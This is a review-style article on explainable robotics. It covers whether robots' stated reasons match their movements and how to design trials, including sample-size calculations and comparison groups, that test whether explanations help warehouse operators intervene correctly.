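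Karnik and colleagues also trained a separate program to detect and correct false reasons. It raised the share of correct reasons from 76% to 90% for Alpamayo 1.5, and collisions in 300 difficult scenes fell from 46 to 32. Correcting the arm's reasons did not change how often it succeeded at its tasks. A firm should therefore check that a robot acts on its reasons before paying to make them more accurate.

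Developers can train a model to give explanations that are consistent with its movements, but Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model could pass every consistency check and still choose its movements in some other way. They rewarded a driving model when its description of the scene, its justification and its movement were consistent. All three were consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a version trained only to follow human drivers' paths. They then inserted fires, falling cyclists and other hazards into 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly in both words and movement in about five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in about three (4.6%), which is too few to establish a difference.

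Explanations of a robot written by a separate language model need their own check. Zhang and colleagues found that the model invented far fewer statements when it received the path through a surrogate tree. But how often it invented statements did not correlate significantly with how well it predicted the robot's next action, so good predictions don't guarantee that the accompanying text is true.

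Replacing a robot's reason before it acts requires the supplier's help. A buyer without that help can change the scene, such as by removing the pallet, and check whether both the reason and the movement change. Manalu and colleagues did this by erasing objects from camera images. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, but the movement did not always follow the new reason. A robot that fails this test has given an unfaithful reason, but passing is not proof of a faithful one, because the robot's words and movements may respond separately to the same image, as ORION's do.

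## Testing whether operators do better with explanations

A true explanation may still not help the person who reads it. To find out, researchers have to compare people who get explanations with people who do not, and the result depends on what they measure. The table lists the measures from the weakest evidence of better performance to the strongest, except for workload, which is a burden on the operator.

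| Measure | How researchers take it | What a good result means at the warehouse door |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ask which explanation people prefer | Operators would accept the messages |
| Stated trust | Ask how reliable the robot seems | They expect the robot to do well |
| Stated understanding | Ask people to rate their own understanding | They feel they know why it halted |
| Prediction | Describe a situation and ask what the robot will do | They know it will refuse a 90-centimetre gap |
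| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulation, hide the screen and ask what is happening and what comes next | They know which robots are stuck and which are waiting |
| Workload | Use a questionnaire, or count slips in a second task | They have attention left for other robots |
| Fault detection | Plant faults and count how many people find | They notice that the entered width is wrong |
| Intervention | Record what people do, how soon, and whether it was right | They send the right person without delay |

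Operators who can predict what a robot will do may still not perform better. An operator may know that the robot will not drive through any 90-centimetre gap and still send a worker to move the pallet each time.

Many studies go no further than the first few rows of the table. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) used surrogate trees to explain how a robot decides whom to address in a group conversation. Twenty people rated the explanations online for helpfulness and chose the ones they preferred. Their answers can help a designer choose between two versions, but cannot show whether anyone would notice the robot making a mistake. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) examined eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's beliefs and intentions. All eight involved human evaluation, but none reported how many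 interactions succeeded or failed.

Better measures can take little extra effort to collect. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compared ways of telling people what a robot under shared control infers they want. The study collected opinions from 25 people and also logged every joystick movement, so that a program could calculate performance.

### Why ratings can rise when performance does not

Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged guide robot that announces obstacles and turns in about eight words. Twelve people followed it along a corridor. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks.

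One version of the robot named obstacles, and a second also described the planned route. A third gave both kinds of information every two seconds instead of every three. Average satisfaction with the three versions was 3.30, 3.74 and 3.26 out of 5, respectively. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the second and third versions was significant. Trust and satisfaction were so closely correlated ($r=0.949$) that the two questionnaires may have measured almost the same thing.

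Neither questionnaire measured how well people walked. Some participants bumped into walls or support beams that the robot's detector did not recognise, and the robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist. Young and colleagues mention both problems but compare the versions only on ratings. Both blind participants said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite, but it presumably sounded just as definite when it announced the nonexistent turns.

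Users' ratings of explanations can differ from their performance with them for several reasons. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that satisfaction reflects users' preferences and opinions, and instead tests whether people can judge an AI's decisions correctly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) warns that people who read long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

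People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, then 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always accepting its answer. The same caution applies to the ratings in the MIRIAM study and in Winikoff's contrastive study.

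### Measuring calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured this behaviour directly. They explain that trust scores cannot replace such measurements because people may trust a system only because it agrees with them, or may rely on one they distrust when they have no choice. Among the studies that tried to improve reliance, seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect.

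A test therefore has to include cases in which the robot is wrong, and count two kinds of error. A needless override is an intervention when the robot was right. A missed override is a failure to intervene when it was wrong. If the robot is wrong in a share $q$ of cases, the share of correct responses is

$$C=(1-q)(1-U)+q(1-M)$$

Here $U$ is the share of right decisions that operators override, and $M$ is the share of wrong decisions that they accept. Suppose explanations make operators more accepting in general, so that $U$ falls from 20% to 10% but $M$ rises from 30% to 60%. The apparent effect then depends on how often the robot is wrong during the test:

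| Robot wrong in | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 80% | 90% |
| 20% of cases | 78% | 80% |
| 40% of cases | 76% | 70% |

The operators behave the same way in every row. A trial in which the robot is always right would show a large benefit, even though explanations double the share of the robot's mistakes that operators miss. In the second row, explanations prevent eight needless overrides per 100 cases but cause operators to miss six more necessary ones. The firm is worse off if a missed override costs more than 1.33 times as much as a needless one.

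Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and did not improve their joint performance with the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that written explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Accuracy did not change, but the time people took to decide varied a great deal.

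The explanation can also be wrong when the robot is right. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes a simulation of chocolate factory inspection in which highlights showed which parts of an image had led to the AI's decision. The highlights made people faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on whether the AI and the highlights were accurate. A warehouse trial should therefore include a justified halt with a false explanation, as well as a mistaken halt with a true one.

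### Helping people recover a failed robot

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova tested whether explanations help non-experts find the cause of a failure and a solution. They simulated a robot that moves objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter and can fail in six ways. Participants saw animated snapshots of each failure and tried to identify its cause and solution. No one got explanations for the first six failures. For the next 12, one group still got none, while the other four got messages that named the failed action. Three of those four groups also got the action's context, the last successful action, or both.

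For example, if an object was out of sight, the shortest message was that the robot could not find it, and the version with context added that the object was hidden from view. People identified causes significantly better with context than with no explanation or only the failed action. They also chose solutions better with context than with no explanation, although the overall effect of context on solutions only approached significance.

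For faults that were not visible in the scene, such as a failure inside the software, the fullest message significantly improved identification of both causes and solutions compared with no explanation. For visible faults, it significantly improved only identification of causes. Explanations may therefore be more useful for a wrongly entered width than for a pallet the operator can see on camera.

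The test favored the explanations. A message that the object is hidden from view almost states the answer, so the scores partly measure whether people read it. The scripted messages were true, so nobody had to detect a false one. Das and colleagues wanted to study novices, so they also excluded ten of their 80 recruits who got everything right in the first part. That left 13 to 15 people per group, all recruited online, and none of them had to operate the robot.

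### Helping people teach a robot arm

Explanations can also guide people who correct a robot by demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a real robot arm that had to carry a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The robot learns how much each goal matters from demonstrations in which people move the arm. If the arm's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the robot cannot tell whether people consider that distance unimportant or forgot about it.

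Twelve people gave additional demonstrations under three conditions:

- The robot asked for demonstrations without any guidance.
- It first performed the movement it had learned so far.
- It named the goal it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop.

After the explanation, the movements the robot rated best came 0.021 closer to the true goals on a normalised scale. In the other two conditions they ended up slightly further away, by 0.018 without guidance and 0.016 after the robot's own movement. The explanation condition differed significantly from both.

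Much of this gain came from the learning program. When the robot named a goal, the program gave the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about that goal. Without this weighting, the result in the explanation condition was −0.017, about the same as in the others. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly. The explanation still contributed, because it justified the assumption that people were paying attention to the named goal. People who had only watched the robot's movement often misidentified the neglected goal.

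Participants did not notice much benefit. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's movement and two preferred no guidance. Workload scores did not differ significantly (25.6 with the explanation and about 28 in the other conditions), and demonstrations took about the same time. Measuring only preference or workload would have missed the improvement. The explanation always named the right goal, so the experiment does not show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong one.

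### A trial with factory workers

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, carried out a rare experiment with working industrial staff. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. All of them saw an AI's quality score for each board, and one of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect.

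The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the percentage of normal images and the percentage of abnormal images that people judged correctly.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
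| Right AI scores overridden | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrong AI scores accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers made fewer needless overrides and accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes, so their reliance on it was better calibrated. They worked as fast as the others, at about five seconds per image. The radiologists also made fewer needless overrides but accepted more of the AI's mistakes. If both errors are equally harmful, that tradeoff is worthwhile unless the AI is wrong more than 58% of the time. It is less worthwhile if missing a lesion is much worse than a false alarm.

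The heatmap probably worked well in the factory because workers could check it immediately against a picture of a faultless board. A warehouse operator could similarly check a highlighted pallet on a camera image, but a wrong width in the settings would not be visible there. Workers with heatmaps did only slightly better than the AI alone, which reached 95.6%. None of the robot studies described here compared how working operators of industrial robots intervene with and without explanations.

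### Reviews of joint performance

Reviews that combine many experiments are less favourable to explanations than the Siemens trial. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people with explained AI advice did better than people without AI, but found no gain over AI advice without explanations.

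Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covered 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, AI advice with explanations improved performance only slightly more than advice without them. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly in their effect, so the type of explanation alone does not account for the mixed results.

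Two reviews by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached different conclusions about explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to collect results on generative AI from 420 papers, and found that people's gain over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation ($p=0.002$).

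The newer result is limited evidence about the effect of explanations because it compares different studies. The systems that gave explanations may also have been more accurate or been used for more suitable tasks. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and say it does not establish causes.

Both reviews found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations in the 2024 review and 0.35 in the 2026 review. At the warehouse door, an operator and robot together could likewise do worse than the robot alone if its recovery behaviours usually work and an operator with a convincing explanation interrupts them. A trial should therefore also record what the robot would have done without help.

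These reviews may underestimate the value of explaining why a robot has halted. In the typical experiment, the AI has already given an answer, and the explanation only adds reasons for it. A halt alone doesn't show the operator what is wrong, so the explanation may supply the diagnosis itself. This could be one reason why the fault-recovery study found a clearer benefit.

### How many people a trial needs

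Suppose a firm hopes that explanations will raise the share of correct interventions from 60% to 75%. If each person responds to one halt, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $\bar p$ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The result is about 152 people per group, or 304 for two groups.

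Few studies are that large. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) counted participants in 121 user studies and found an average of 95 in total, with fewer than 100 in 81 of the studies. The studies above had these sizes:

| Study | People | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, first experiment | 70 | Five groups, 12 failures per person in the second part |
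| Merker and colleagues | 12 | Everyone tried all three conditions |
| Young and colleagues | 12 | Everyone tried all three versions |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | 48 | Two groups, 200 images per person |
| *What Is My Robot Thinking?* | 25 | Everyone tried all the interfaces |

With 14 people per group and one response each, a trial would have only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, so a null result would be little evidence that explanations have no effect. By the same formula, detecting even a rise from 60% to 100% would require 15 people per group.

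### What repeated measures and simulators save

Asking each person to handle several halts reduces the number of people needed, but less than it might seem to. Someone who is good at finding faults will tend to do well every time, so their responses are not independent. If each person gives $m$ responses and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the number per group becomes

$$n_m=152\times\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

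| Halts per person | People per group, $\rho=0.2$ | People per group, $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 |
| 4 | 61 | 95 |
| 12 | 41 | 83 |
| 50 | 33 | 78 |

With 12 halts and a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 41 people per group, about three times as many as Das and colleagues had. Adding more halts soon stops helping. The halts should also have different causes, because 12 halts caused by pallets would show only how operators deal with pallets.

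The number of people needed also depends on how many of the 12 halts are ones where the robot is wrong. If there are only three, each person gives three responses about missed overrides, and detecting a change of the same size in missed overrides takes 71 people per group. Including more mistakes would reduce the number of people needed, but it could make operators more suspicious than they are at work.

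Comparing people with themselves reduces the number of participants needed the most. If everyone handles six halts with explanations and six without, differences in skill between people largely cancel out. At a correlation of 0.2, the study then needs about 21 people in total instead of 82. This calculation assumes that explanations help everyone equally and that nothing carries over between the two conditions. The second assumption may fail at the doorway, because an operator who has learned that the entered width can be wrong will check it at later halts too.

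A simulator makes it practical to test operators on repeated halts. A real robot that halts 60 times a month takes about six days to produce 12 halts, and researchers can't choose the causes. In a simulator, an operator could work through 12 chosen halts in about an hour, including some caused by faults that are rare or dangerous in the warehouse.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure such interventions. The researchers asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and help it once in each of four scenarios. Everyone watched recorded runs, so they all saw the same events before intervening. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with the moment the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, then ran the simulation forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.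 A warehouse version could also run the simulation forward, both with and without the operator's intervention.

### Choosing the comparison groups

A group without explanations is necessary but not sufficient. Any message may alert the operator or add a number that would have been just as useful on its own. Four groups can separate these effects:

| Group | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Only that the robot has stopped |
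| Raw status data | Gap 90 cm, entered width 84 cm, margin 5 cm |
| Empty explanation | "I have stopped at the door. I could not carry on because I found no way forward." |
| Real explanation | "The gap is 90 cm wide. I need 94 because my settings give my width as 84." |

The last two messages each have 17 words, so a difference in their results comes from their content, not their length. If the real explanation does no better than the raw data, the firm can display the numbers and save the cost of an explainer. With one response per person, four groups of 152 require 608 people. The firm should choose its main comparison in advance, since testing every pair of groups would require more people or produce more false positives.

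*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw only an AI's predictions, and people who saw predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. Without the group that saw only predictions, the researchers might have credited the explanations with a gain that came from the predictions.

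### Faults that make a trial misleading

Students and other novices often stand in for operators. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and the participants who identified robot failures in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* were mostly young and highly educated. Jiang and colleagues found that novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to recover. An explanation that gets a novice to wait could therefore be useless to an operator who would have waited anyway. However, that study had only five experienced participants, and its statistical test appears to have counted each person's four interventions as independent.

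Videos are a poor substitute for live control because a viewer can pick the right cause from a list without having to notice the halt, decide whether it is worth interrupting other work, or act before the aisle fills up. Live trials should also measure workload while the operator supervises other robots. In the guide-robot study, the sighted participants found the more frequent messages excessive, though the two blind participants did not report being overloaded.

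The order of conditions can make guidance look more helpful than it is. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) tested people who remotely controlled a robot to fix faults in an automated laboratory. Everyone worked first without guidance and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, a limitation noted in the paper. Merker and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning two people to each of the six possible orders.

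A single session cannot show what happens as operators get used to the explanations. The first message about a wrong width setting may save half an hour, but the tenth may add little because everyone already checks the settings. Operators could also start to over-rely on the explanations and stop checking after seeing 50 correct ones in a row. A firm can look for both changes by running a trial for several months and occasionally staging a halt with a known cause.
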